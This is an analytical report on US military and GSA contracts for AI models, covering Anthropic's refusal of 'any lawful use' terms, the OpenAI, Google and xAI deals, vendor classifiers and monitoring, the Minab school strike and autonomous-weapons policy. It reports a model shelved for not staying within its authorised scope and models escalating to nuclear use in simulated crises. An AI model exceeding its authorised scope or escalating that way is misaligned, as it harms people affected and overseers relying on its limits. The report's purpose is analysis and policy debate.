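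After strong objections from industry, GSA published a much narrower draft on 17 June. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) reports that the new draft dropped the "any lawful" licence and the rule against refusals. It instead limited the government to each contract's purposes and scope of work, and to the model's commercially available features (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026). Sellers could therefore see, before signing, what work they were agreeing to support.

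GSA issued the final clause on 28 September, and it took effect on 19 October. It is a class deviation, a departure from GSA's regulations that remains policy until the agency withdraws it or completes formal rulemaking. According to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, the clause applies to new GSA solicitations in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data, and contracting officers may add it to existing contracts.

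Neither MeriTalk nor FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* mentions a return of the "any lawful" licence in the final version. This suggests that the narrower approach survived, but it does not establish the exact wording. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) notes that the clause still overrides a seller's commercial agreements where they conflict with it, but without a broad licence, fewer usage restrictions would conflict. FedScoop also reports that the government may now suspend use of a model at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the seller had fixed a performance problem.

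### The Pentagon's deadline

Hegseth's 180-day deadline for a standard clause passed on 8 July 2026, and it remains unclear whether the under secretary finished one in time. LexBlog noted after Hegseth's January speech that the department had not yet released its contract language. Negotiators could press for the same terms without a standard clause, as they had with Anthropic the previous autumn. The Pentagon generally needs a supplier's consent to change the licence terms of an existing contract, but it could make that consent a condition of future business.

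## What other AI developers agreed to

OpenAI accepted an "any lawful use" clause on 27 February 2026, the day Anthropic's deadline expired, but claimed to have kept limits very similar to Anthropic's. The Decoder's *OpenAI signs Pentagon deal for classified AI networks*, citing the New York Times, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed to allow use for all lawful purposes and negotiated the right to build technical safeguards into the company's own systems.

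The next day OpenAI published parts of the contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The company listed three "red lines" that rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. It claimed that the agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. OpenAI has not published the full contract, so outsiders can examine only the clauses it quoted.

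### The weapons clause

The quoted text allows the Pentagon to use the system "for all lawful purposes" but forbids using it to direct autonomous weapons independently "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The ban applies only where another rule already requires human control. Warren (2026), a Democratic senator, pointed out in a July letter to Hegseth about the contracts that no law prohibits the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which may not amount to human control. A commander who had complied with the directive could argue that the contract allowed the system to direct such a weapon, a use that Anthropic's restriction would have ruled out.

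The limit on other high-stakes decisions works the same way, since it covers only decisions that already require a human's approval.

OpenAI may have gained a little more from a sentence that requires rigorous verification and testing of AI in autonomous systems under the weapons directive "dtd 25 January 2023". The Pentagon already had to follow that directive, but citing the dated version could preserve the testing requirement if a later version weakens it. This could soon matter, because Trump ordered an update of the directive in June.

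OpenAI told critics that the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", and that its models must therefore still meet current standards if the government loosens the rules. In the published text, however, only the directive is tied to a date. The sentence on human control mentions "Department policy" without one. Lawfare notes that the public cannot assess how the commitment to today's rules works without seeing the full agreement, and that the quoted limits leave interpretation largely to the Pentagon.

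Altman described his principle as "human responsibility for the use of force". The Decoder distinguishes this from the human oversight Anthropic wanted, because an organisation can assign responsibility after a weapon has fired. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* finds Altman's wording close to existing Pentagon policy.

### The surveillance clauses

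The February text required intelligence work to comply with the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, and with the main statutes, presidential order and directives on intelligence. Agencies already had to comply with all of these. The text also banned "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, but only "as consistent with these authorities". An agency that followed any written procedure could say its monitoring was constrained. The text barred use for domestic law enforcement except as permitted by the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the military's role in policing, and other law.

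Under these terms, the analyst who profiles a city from purchased phone-location records could probably have used OpenAI's model if the agency had authority to analyse them. Critics noticed the gap within days. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher quoted by TechRadar, acknowledged that the original language "left legitimate questions unanswered" about new ways AI could enable legal surveillance. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Altman wrote that the hurried deal "just looked opportunistic and sloppy".

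OpenAI and the Pentagon added two sentences to their agreement on 2 March. The first bars the Pentagon, "consistent with applicable laws", from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. The second records the Pentagon's understanding that this ban covers deliberate tracking or monitoring, including through "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information".

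The published contract goes beyond existing law most clearly where it mentions purchased data. On a natural reading, the analyst could no longer use OpenAI's model to profile every resident, even from records the agency had bought lawfully. The government might argue that "consistent with applicable laws" limits the ban to surveillance that is already illegal. But the words about purchased data would then have almost no effect, which counts against that reading.

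The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave a larger loophole. EFF, a digital-rights group, objects that the government has for years described its mass collection of Americans' communications as incidental to foreign surveillance. If the analyst searched the same phone records for one foreign suspect's contacts, the model might process every resident's movements, and the agency could still maintain that it had deliberately monitored only the suspect. Tech Policy Press also asks how the amendment applies to incidental collection in large datasets.

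OpenAI also reported that the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use the services without a new agreement. That assurance does not appear in the contract language OpenAI quoted, and it may cover less than readers assumed. Poulson, in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*, found that OpenAI had an active $3.5 million contract with the Pentagon's cyberwarfare command when it made the announcement. Cyber Command is a military command rather than an intelligence agency, so the contract does not contradict the assurance. But it is closely connected to the NSA, and Paul Nakasone, now on OpenAI's board, previously led both at once.

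### OpenAI's technical safeguards

OpenAI's main answer to its critics is that the contract's wording is only one layer of protection. It says it supplies its models only through the cloud, from data centres that users reach over a network, and does not install them on "edge devices", such as a computer aboard a drone. OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need such a device. This is true of a drone that has to keep working after an enemy jams its communications. But a drone that stays connected could receive targets chosen by a model in a distant data centre, so cloud-only deployment does not rule out every autonomous weapon.

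OpenAI also says it has "full discretion" over its safety stack, meaning the trained safeguards and separate programs that restrict what the model does. It says it can run and update classifiers to check independently that nobody crosses its red lines. This would give OpenAI much more control over its model than Anthropic has over Claude Gov, whose monitor blocks nothing and produces scores that Anthropic cannot read.

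If OpenAI's account is accurate, the Pentagon let OpenAI keep a technical means of blocking requests while punishing another supplier for a contract term that the supplier could not enforce. This may be because OpenAI conceded the principle Hegseth cared about, that the law sets the limits, and presented its safeguards as a way to make the product work properly. Altman said the Pentagon wanted such safeguards too.

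The arrangement seems to conflict with NSPM-11, which Trump signed three months later. Agencies must now ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system or materially change it without approval. OpenAI can adjust its classifier at its own discretion, which seems to let it do both. Neither side has published an explanation of how the contract is compatible with the memorandum.

The third safeguard is OpenAI's staff. Engineers with security clearances help the government use the system, and safety researchers with clearances are "in the loop". A contract document dated 27 February, which The Intercept obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit, confirms part of this (Biddle, 2026, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*). The document allows OpenAI engineers to work in "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands. An engineer there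 might notice a prohibited use, although the job is to help the customer. The Pentagon redacted the whole "System Oversight" section, which might have shown whether OpenAI's staff can inspect or stop anything.

*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a contract version, disclosed through the lawsuit, that called for a model with "minimal refusal rates". A separate document signed by both sides on 6 February indicates that OpenAI had agreed to that version. OpenAI replied that the text was an early Pentagon draft, that it had rejected the language and that the signed contract does not contain it. A government lawyer first confirmed to The Intercept that the document was the signed contract, then told the publication hours later to disregard the confirmation. Both sides' accounts show at least that the Pentagon wanted to change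 how the model behaved as well as what the contract allowed.

OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the government broke the agreement. It would first have to detect the breach and then decide whether one forbidden project justified withdrawing from all its other work under the contract.

### What Google, xAI and the others accepted

Elon Musk's company xAI signed a deal with the Pentagon before OpenAI did. *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (Axios, 2026) reported on 23 February that xAI had accepted the "all lawful use" standard Anthropic was refusing. A defence official confirmed the deal to Axios. Neither xAI nor the Pentagon has published any limits on Grok's use. xAI is now part of SpaceX, and the Pentagon named SpaceX instead of xAI when it listed its suppliers in May.

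Google followed in late April, amending an existing contract to allow its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". Most of what is known about the terms comes from the technology news site The Information. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) cites the site's report that Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request. Android Authority's *Google is back in the defense business* (2026) adds that Google reportedly has no veto over how the Pentagon uses the models.

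Google said it was proud to support national security alongside other AI laboratories, in a statement quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). A spokesperson also said the company was committed to a consensus against using AI for surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight". Nobody has shown that the Pentagon agreed to this position.

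On 1 May the Pentagon announced that eight companies had agreed to deploy their technology on classified networks for "lawful operational use" (War Department, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*). Several mainly supply cloud services or chips, so their terms may differ a good deal from the model developers' agreements. Reflection, a start-up founded by former Google DeepMind researchers, had not yet announced a commercial product, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

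| Company | Date (2026) | Permitted uses | Stated limits | Means of enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 27 February, amended 2 March | "All lawful purposes" | Clauses on weapons, high-stakes decisions and surveillance, including purchased data; full contract unpublished | Classifiers, cloud-only deployment, cleared staff and termination, according to OpenAI; oversight section redacted |
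| xAI (now part of SpaceX) | Reported 23 February; on the 1 May list | "All lawful use" | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| Google | Reported 28 April; on the 1 May list | "Any lawful government purpose", as reported | Public statement on human oversight; contract terms unpublished | Reportedly no veto; safety settings adjustable at the government's request; contract unpublished |
| Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle | Announced 1 May | "Lawful operational use" | Unpublished | Unpublished |

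Warren asked Hegseth to provide the full terms by 20 July. She also asked whether they were the same for all eight companies and whether the Pentagon had offered any of them language it had not offered Anthropic. The answer to the second question would show whether the Pentagon objected to Anthropic's restrictions or to Anthropic itself. The documents released to Biddle by September included OpenAI's classified-network contract but not the other companies' equivalents.

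### How employees responded

More than 560 Google employees signed an open letter urging their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse a classified deal of this kind. News of the agreement broke within hours of the letter's publication, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*. Fortune (2026) puts the number of signatories at close to 600 and reports that Google's leadership did not yield. Google had yielded in 2018, when the Project Maven letter drew more than 3,000 signatures.

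The smaller number of signatures may explain part of the difference, but Google's situation had also changed. In 2018 it was deciding whether to renew one programme. By 2026 it had dropped its pledges on weapons and surveillance, and its main competitors had already accepted the Pentagon's terms.

In February of that year, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones after an internal ethics review, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Tom's Hardware. The company can still supply the Pentagon with a general model for any lawful purpose, possibly including work on similar weapons.

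OpenAI changed the contract within three days of the criticism. Brown's comments show that at least some staff shared the outside critics' concerns about surveillance, though it is hard to separate the staff's influence from that of the public reaction. The critics also made a narrow request that OpenAI could meet while keeping the deal, whereas the Google letter asked for a refusal.

### Microsoft and the Israeli military

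In September 2025 Microsoft held a military customer to its terms of service, which forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. On 6 August, after an investigation with the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, the Guardian had reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store Palestinians' phone calls. According to Amnesty International, the system collected, replayed and analysed millions of calls from Gaza and the West Bank.

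Microsoft opened a review after the article appeared. On 25 September it announced that it had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting and had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services. According to TRT World (2025), the evidence it cited concerned the Israeli defence ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands. A cloud company can see such information in its own records, but those records would not show that the stored files were intercepted calls. Microsoft acted only after journalists had supplied that context.

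The seven weeks between the article and the cut-off gave the unit time to prepare. According to the Guardian report reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the unit appears to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of publication, and intelligence sources said it planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military commented to the Guardian. Lawfare reports that Israeli officials told local media the unit had backed up its data before losing access. The officials had an interest in playing down the damage, but their account is consistent with the reported transfer.

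Microsoft's enforcement succeeded in that the unit lost the services it had misused, while the company kept supplying the ministry with other products. Microsoft could withdraw only those services because they ran in its own data centres. Anthropic cannot cut off Claude Gov this way on a classified network, and journalists are less likely to learn what happens there. OpenAI's safeguards might let it detect a breach without relying on a leak, if they work as it claims.

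### What competition does to restrictions

The usual objection to a supplier's restrictions is that if another company will sell the same service, a refusal changes little except who supplies it. Unit 8200's reported plan to move to Amazon is one example. Project Maven also continued with Palantir after Google left. In 2026, the Pentagon had an agreement with xAI four days before Anthropic's deadline and one with OpenAI within hours of it.

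The Pentagon encourages this competition. It said its May agreements would prevent "AI vendor lock", or dependence on one supplier. That is a sensible aim for any large buyer, especially after Claude had been the only model on the Pentagon's classified networks. Having several suppliers also weakens each company's bargaining position. Warren cited a New York Times report that officials hoped the new deals would push Anthropic to drop its reservations about "any lawful use".

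Even so, replacing a supplier takes time when its product is ahead of its rivals or built into daily work. Biddle cites a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command used Claude in the bombing of Iran, including for "target identification", despite Hegseth's ban. Trump's order gave the Pentagon six months to phase Claude out, so this use may not have breached it. But if the military could have switched easily, it would have had little reason to keep relying on a company it had just called a security risk.

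Anthropic's refusal may also have affected what other developers agreed to. It drew attention to purchased data just as OpenAI was announcing its deal, and OpenAI added a clause on that subject. OpenAI had asked the Pentagon to offer its terms to every AI company. If other developers had insisted on the same clause, it could have become an industry minimum. Google's agreement two months later was reportedly more permissive, so there is no sign that this happened.

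A company's refusal is most likely to prevent a use when its rivals cannot match its product or also refuse the work. By May 2026 the Pentagon had several alternatives to Claude, and none of their makers had publicly made supply conditional on a ban like Anthropic's. A refusal still keeps the company's own model out of work it considers wrong or unsafe, but it does not protect people who are watched or targeted with a rival's model. They could be worse off if that model is less reliable.

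## Whether current AI can be trusted to select and attack targets

Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare covers less of the military's use of AI than one might expect from its name. Whether it applies depends on what a human still does after software finds a target and before a weapon hits it.

### Degrees of autonomy

Suppose an army is looking for an enemy missile launcher. A decision-support system searches satellite images and intelligence reports and proposes coordinates. The system may be wrong, but no strike happens unless an officer checks the proposal and orders one.

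A supervised weapon finds and attacks targets on its own while an operator watches and can stop it. Many warships carry guns that work this way against incoming missiles. Because the weapon fires unless the operator intervenes, the quality of the supervision depends on what information the operator has and how much time there is to react.

A commander sends a fully autonomous weapon into an area to look for launchers, and it selects and attacks them without further human action. Nobody may be able to intervene, for instance if the enemy has jammed the weapon's radio link.

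The Pentagon's main policy on such weapons, Directive 3000.09, defines the categories a little differently. It classes a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, the weapon can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, even if an operator supervises it. A weapon that attacks only what an operator has selected is "semi-autonomous". People who use the word "autonomous" may therefore be talking about different weapons. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes this lack of agreement as a critical gap in the Pentagon's push to put AI into weapons.

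Amodei has said he objects to weapons that take humans out of the loop entirely and automate both selecting and engaging targets. That description clearly covers fully autonomous weapons and excludes decision support. It is less clear whether it covers supervised weapons, which the directive treats as autonomous even though a person who can stop them is arguably still in the loop. Anthropic and the Pentagon would have had to settle that question if the restriction had stayed in the contract.

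The US military already uses Claude for decision support. Manson and Chang report in *Don't know if Claude AI used in strike at Iran school* that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, uses the Maven Smart System with Claude and other AI tools to generate "points of interest" and speed up its work against Iran. Anthropic permits this. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) argues that the Pentagon should treat the software that links detection to attack as a weapon system in its own right. This argument has some merit because an officer who approves the last step may be choosing from a list that software has already filtered and ranked.

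### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war and the day after Anthropic's deadline expired, two US Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school and its grounds in Minab, in southern Iran. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. Drop Site News counted at least 156 dead, 120 of them children, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026). Iranian officials reported at least 175 dead.

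By late September the United States had not publicly accepted responsibility, although a preliminary military investigation had found it responsible by March, as Barnes, Schmitt and colleagues reported in *U.S. at fault in strike on school in Iran, preliminary inquiry says*. Officers at Central Command had created the target coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. The school building had once been part of the neighbouring Revolutionary Guard navy base, and the data still labelled it a military target.

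American records had contained the mistake for years. Satellite images showed walls between the school and the base by 2017, and painted play areas by 2018. According to a Bloomberg report cited by the Los Angeles Times, one analyst noticed changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main database used for targeting.

AI's contribution is less clear. Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation said anonymously that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag stale information. The site was entered into Maven with its old classification and came out as a recommended target for the first day. Palantir responded that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. These accounts could both be true,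 because software can process an obsolete record as designed and still mislead people who assume it has checked the record.

Nobody has publicly established whether Claude helped select the school. Amodei said in June that he did not know, because Anthropic cannot see how the military uses its models. He also said the use had not violated the company's policies, and that the military had obeyed the principle that "a human makes the final decision". On the known facts he is right about the policy, because even if Claude had proposed the school as a target, officers would still have chosen to attack it, and the restriction would have allowed Claude's role.

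Amodei went on to say that the strike illustrates why human decision-making matters so much. It is an awkward example, because humans made the final decision at Minab. It shows that a human decision can fail when everyone involved relies on the same bad record, but it provides no direct evidence of how a fully autonomous weapon would have performed.

The Pentagon's full report on the Iran school strike might clarify the role of AI, but Hegseth's advisers intended to withhold it until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon said in October that the investigation was still under way, but officials had told reporters that it had been nearly complete for months.

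### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site, calls this the American counterpart to the standards of allies such as Britain.

The directive does not give "appropriate" a fixed meaning. A commander exercises some judgment by deciding where and when to release a weapon and what kinds of targets it may attack, even if nobody approves each attack. A fully autonomous weapon can therefore meet the standard.

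The Pentagon issued its directive on autonomous weapons in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. Garamone (2023) reported in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* that the directive's core stayed the same. Breaking Defense reported that the text grew from 15 pages to 24, adding ethical principles, a flowchart of go/no-go decisions and a working group to guide officials through the process, but no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. Klare (2023) wrote in *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment* that the revision seemed designed to help the military field such weapons. A clearer procedure can do that without lowering the formal standard, because developers know what evidence they need for approval.

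An autonomous weapon must pass a senior review before formal development and another before the military fields it, unless it is exempt. The reviewers include the Defense Department's top policy official and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They consider whether the weapon will work as intended in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, whether it will stay within the time and area the commander set, and whether it complies with the law of war. Exempt weapons include supervised ones that defend bases or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks. The deputy defense secretary can also waive the review for urgent military need.

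Outsiders cannot check how strictly the Pentagon reviews autonomous weapons. A spokesperson said the department could not comment on the process for any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported on ten military AI projects, including some that identify targets automatically. Four of the ten officials it surveyed said their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's tenets for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment (KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026)). Without monitoring, the military may not notice that a system performs worse in combat than it did in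 tests. The survey cannot show how many AI weapons are unsafe, because the Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects, some of the ten were at an early stage, and the tenets are guidance rather than binding rules.

The office responsible for this guidance is also understaffed. By February it had filled three of its ten authorised posts, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). By April, 29 of the 64 efforts in the Pentagon's responsible-AI plan remained unfinished. Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the office was being restructured under the department's research and engineering branch, headed by Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic.

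### The update ordered in June

Trump's memorandum NSPM-11 gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. He must also review it every year. CSIS notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes the argument that followed in Washington over whether the existing safeguards were adequate.

No revised text appears to be public, so it is uncertain whether Hegseth met the deadline or kept the human-judgment standard.

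Trump gave only general instructions for the update. It should ensure "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command and operational authorities, and it must fit the memorandum's wider policy. That policy requires testing and calls for reliable, "controllable" systems. The White House text defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed.

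Under a strict reading, that definition would be hard for a drone to meet once it has lost its radio link, because nobody can monitor or correct it during the attack. Yet one of the main reasons to give a drone autonomy is to let it keep operating when the link is lost. Hegseth could adopt a looser reading, under which the military satisfies the requirement by studying results afterwards and withdrawing a weapon that performs badly. Congress might limit his choice, since a Senate panel has approved its own rules on autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

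Other parts of the Pentagon have meanwhile moved towards greater autonomy. In April the Pentagon revised its doctrine on how the armed forces choose targets, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which is based on a Bloomberg article. The doctrine anticipates a shift from systems in which a human starts an action to systems in which AI starts it and a human monitors. It also says that the speed of future war and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", but acknowledges that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas.

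On 30 September Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes together. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the department wants it to begin operating by 1 October 2027. The command's mission refers to "unmanned capabilities", which include drones that a person flies remotely. The Army's plans suggest more autonomy. Its acting secretary ordered faster fielding of "autonomous fires" by fiscal year 2028, according to The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. But that term could also describe a gun that aims itself and then waits for a human to approve the shot.

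### The developer's reliability argument

Amodei argues that current frontier models are not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons, and that such weapons cannot be counted on to exercise the judgment of trained soldiers. The argument holds even if models make no more mistakes than people on average, as long as nobody can yet predict how often or in what circumstances a model will fail in combat.

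There are good reasons to doubt that current AI can be trusted to select and attack targets. Developers test a model on situations they can imagine or reproduce, while an enemy looks for ones they missed. A model that recognises armoured vehicles well in test images may, in smoke or after the enemy changes its camouflage, mistake a farm vehicle for one. A soldier who finds the scene strange can hold fire and ask for help, but an autonomous weapon does so only if its designers have found a way for it to detect when its identification is uncertain.

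Copies of a model also share its faults. A thousand soldiers will make mistakes for different reasons and at different times, but a thousand drones running the same software may all misidentify the same kind of vehicle at once, even if the software's average error rate is low.

### Language models in simulated crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a scholar of strategy at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play national leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. Each turn, the models assessed the opponent, predicted its next move and chose from actions ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Full strategic nuclear attacks were rare, but no model chose to give in or withdraw.

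GPT-5.2's behaviour is especially relevant to reliability because it was restrained in open-ended games but became far more aggressive when it faced a deadline. An evaluator who had tested only the open-ended version could have judged it cautious. A military user would want to know which other details of a scenario make it more aggressive.

These results need a human comparison, since people may also play recklessly when no lives are at stake. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared older language models with 214 national-security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and the experts broadly agreed on many choices, but the models' responses could be more aggressive, and they varied with the model and the instructions. These findings are less alarming than Payne's headline figure, but they still count against replacing an expert with a model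 without extensive testing.

More recently, in September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Reuters. This is directly relevant to autonomous weapons, whose authorised scope would be an area, a period of time and a set of permitted targets. It also shows that a more capable model does not necessarily stay within limits, since Astra was the planned successor to OpenAI's flagship. However, OpenAI found the problem before release, as a competent weapons review should.

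### How far these results apply to weapons

None of this evidence measures how often an autonomous weapon would hit the wrong target. A drone that looks for tanks would probably use a small program trained on images, because the program must run quickly on the drone's own computer. Such a program cannot decide to escalate a nuclear crisis. A chat model's performance in a war game is also little evidence of whether the drone's program can tell a tank from a tractor.

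The findings apply better when a general model directs other systems. A military could use one to interpret a commander's order, divide the work among drones and decide when a target meets the rules. Even if every drone recognised vehicles perfectly, the model might misread the order or exceed its limits. The Pentagon is already building what its chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, described in June as an "interoperable network of AI agents", meaning programs that carry out multi-step tasks. He said it would keep human judgment at the centre of every targeting decision.

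The evidence on Claude supports Anthropic's caution but does not establish an error rate. A fair test would give Claude Gov and trained officers the same realistic and deliberately misleading targeting data and the same amount of time, then compare how often each chose wrongly or exceeded instructions. No public study appears to have done this.

### What a human check can remove

Human reviewers can catch some of an imperfect system's mistakes. In a hypothetical case, software proposes 1,000 targets, and 50 of them (5%) are wrong. If reviewers catch 30 of those (60%), the military attacks 20 wrong targets instead of the 50 it would attack without review.

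Now suppose the reviewers are rushed and catch only 20% of the errors, removing 10 and leaving 40. If commanders also use the time saved to process three times as many targets, the number of mistakes rises again.

| Hypothetical case | Targets proposed | Wrong proposals | Share caught | Wrong targets left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No human check | 1,000 | 50 | 0% | 50 |
| Careful check | 1,000 | 50 | 60% | 20 |
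| Hurried check | 1,000 | 50 | 20% | 40 |
| Careful check, more targets | 3,000 | 150 | 60% | 60 |
| Hurried check, more targets | 3,000 | 150 | 20% | 120 |

Human review lowers the proportion of errors, but the total harm also depends on how many attacks the system makes possible. If a system proposes 3,000 targets and people check them carefully, more wrong targets can remain than if it proposed 1,000 and nobody checked them.

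In this example, an autonomous weapon would match careful human review if its error rate were 2%, and hurried review if it were 4%. The worse the human review, the easier it is for advocates of autonomy to argue that removing it would make little difference. A military that wants to preserve the case for human control therefore has to give reviewers enough time to be useful.

The 60% figure may not apply equally to every kind of error. Suppose 30 of the 50 errors are visible in a recent photograph, while the other 20 come from an old database that both the software and the reviewers rely on. The reviewers might catch all 30 visible errors and none of the others. Another hour with the same database would not help them; they would need an independent source, such as a new image or an analyst who knows the site. Minab appears to be an error of the second kind, although records that could have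 corrected it existed elsewhere.

### Haste and automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily, even when other evidence contradicts it. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn report an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries had to identify aircraft, some with advice from an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The participants were members of the public, and military officers may behave differently, but the result suggests that a brief introduction to an AI tool could make users trust it more without making them better at spotting its mistakes.

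The Los Angeles Times notes that it is not clear why some Central Command staff expected Maven to detect inconsistencies. People familiar with Palantir's contracts said that the government was mainly responsible for data quality, and that users often come to understand such tools differently from what the contract says. Analysts who believe the software has checked a record have less reason to check it themselves.

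The pace of the war made careful review harder. Maven cut much of the staff work of preparing lists of proposed targets from hours to minutes. US forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds on average. That average gives a sense of the number of decisions involved, but not of the time spent on each target, because many people worked in parallel and began before the first strike.

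Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who once directed Project Maven, said officers may use the time AI saves to make more decisions instead of better ones. He also warned that adding Claude to Maven could dilute human judgment. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risks, fears that human approval could become a "rubber stamp". Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told Military Times that service members need to recognise when they should not delegate a decision to a machine.

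The Pentagon had also removed people who might have questioned the software. Hegseth had cut its civilian-harm teams by roughly 90%, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. None of these specialists reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews had become routine but were not mandatory, and it is uncertain whether one would have identified the school.

Since the strike, Central Command has tightened its targeting procedures and used more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul*. Palantir has added a feature to Maven that looks for reasons to disqualify a target, and a person familiar with the work said it had already caught some anomalies. The feature could prevent another strike like the one in Minab if it draws on information the original targeting file lacks. It could also encourage staff to assume again that the software will catch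 whatever they miss.

### Speed, human error and rival programmes

Supporters of autonomy can point to situations in which no human could respond in time. A crew facing dozens of incoming missiles cannot deliberate over each one, and a weapon that needs approval before firing may be useless. This is a strong argument for supervised defences, which the military has used for decades and which the directive partly exempts from senior review. It is a weaker argument against Anthropic's restriction. A defensive gun fires at an approaching missile, which is much easier to classify than a person or a building, and a large language model would be a slow and needlessly complicated way to control the gun.

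Attack drones present a harder case. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* reports an estimate that drones cause about 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine. That figure includes drones with human pilots, so it does not measure the success of autonomous weapons. The article also quotes Hegseth's warning that the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it. Jamming can cut a pilot's link to a drone, which gives an advantage to an army whose drones can finish the attack alone. A compromise is to let the pilot select the target and the drone follow it after losing contact with the pilot. The directive would probably class that as semi-autonomous, and Anthropic's restriction would probably allow it.

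Humans also make terrible targeting errors. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's computer had correctly shown the aircraft climbing, but crew members under pressure reported that it was descending towards them. In August 2021, a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians after American forces misidentified the target. A machine does not panic or tire, and one that performed better than humans in a fair comparison could save lives. Amodei's objection concerns current models, so it does not rule this out. Human error is a reason to test autonomous weapons, but without that comparison it does not show that they are already safer.

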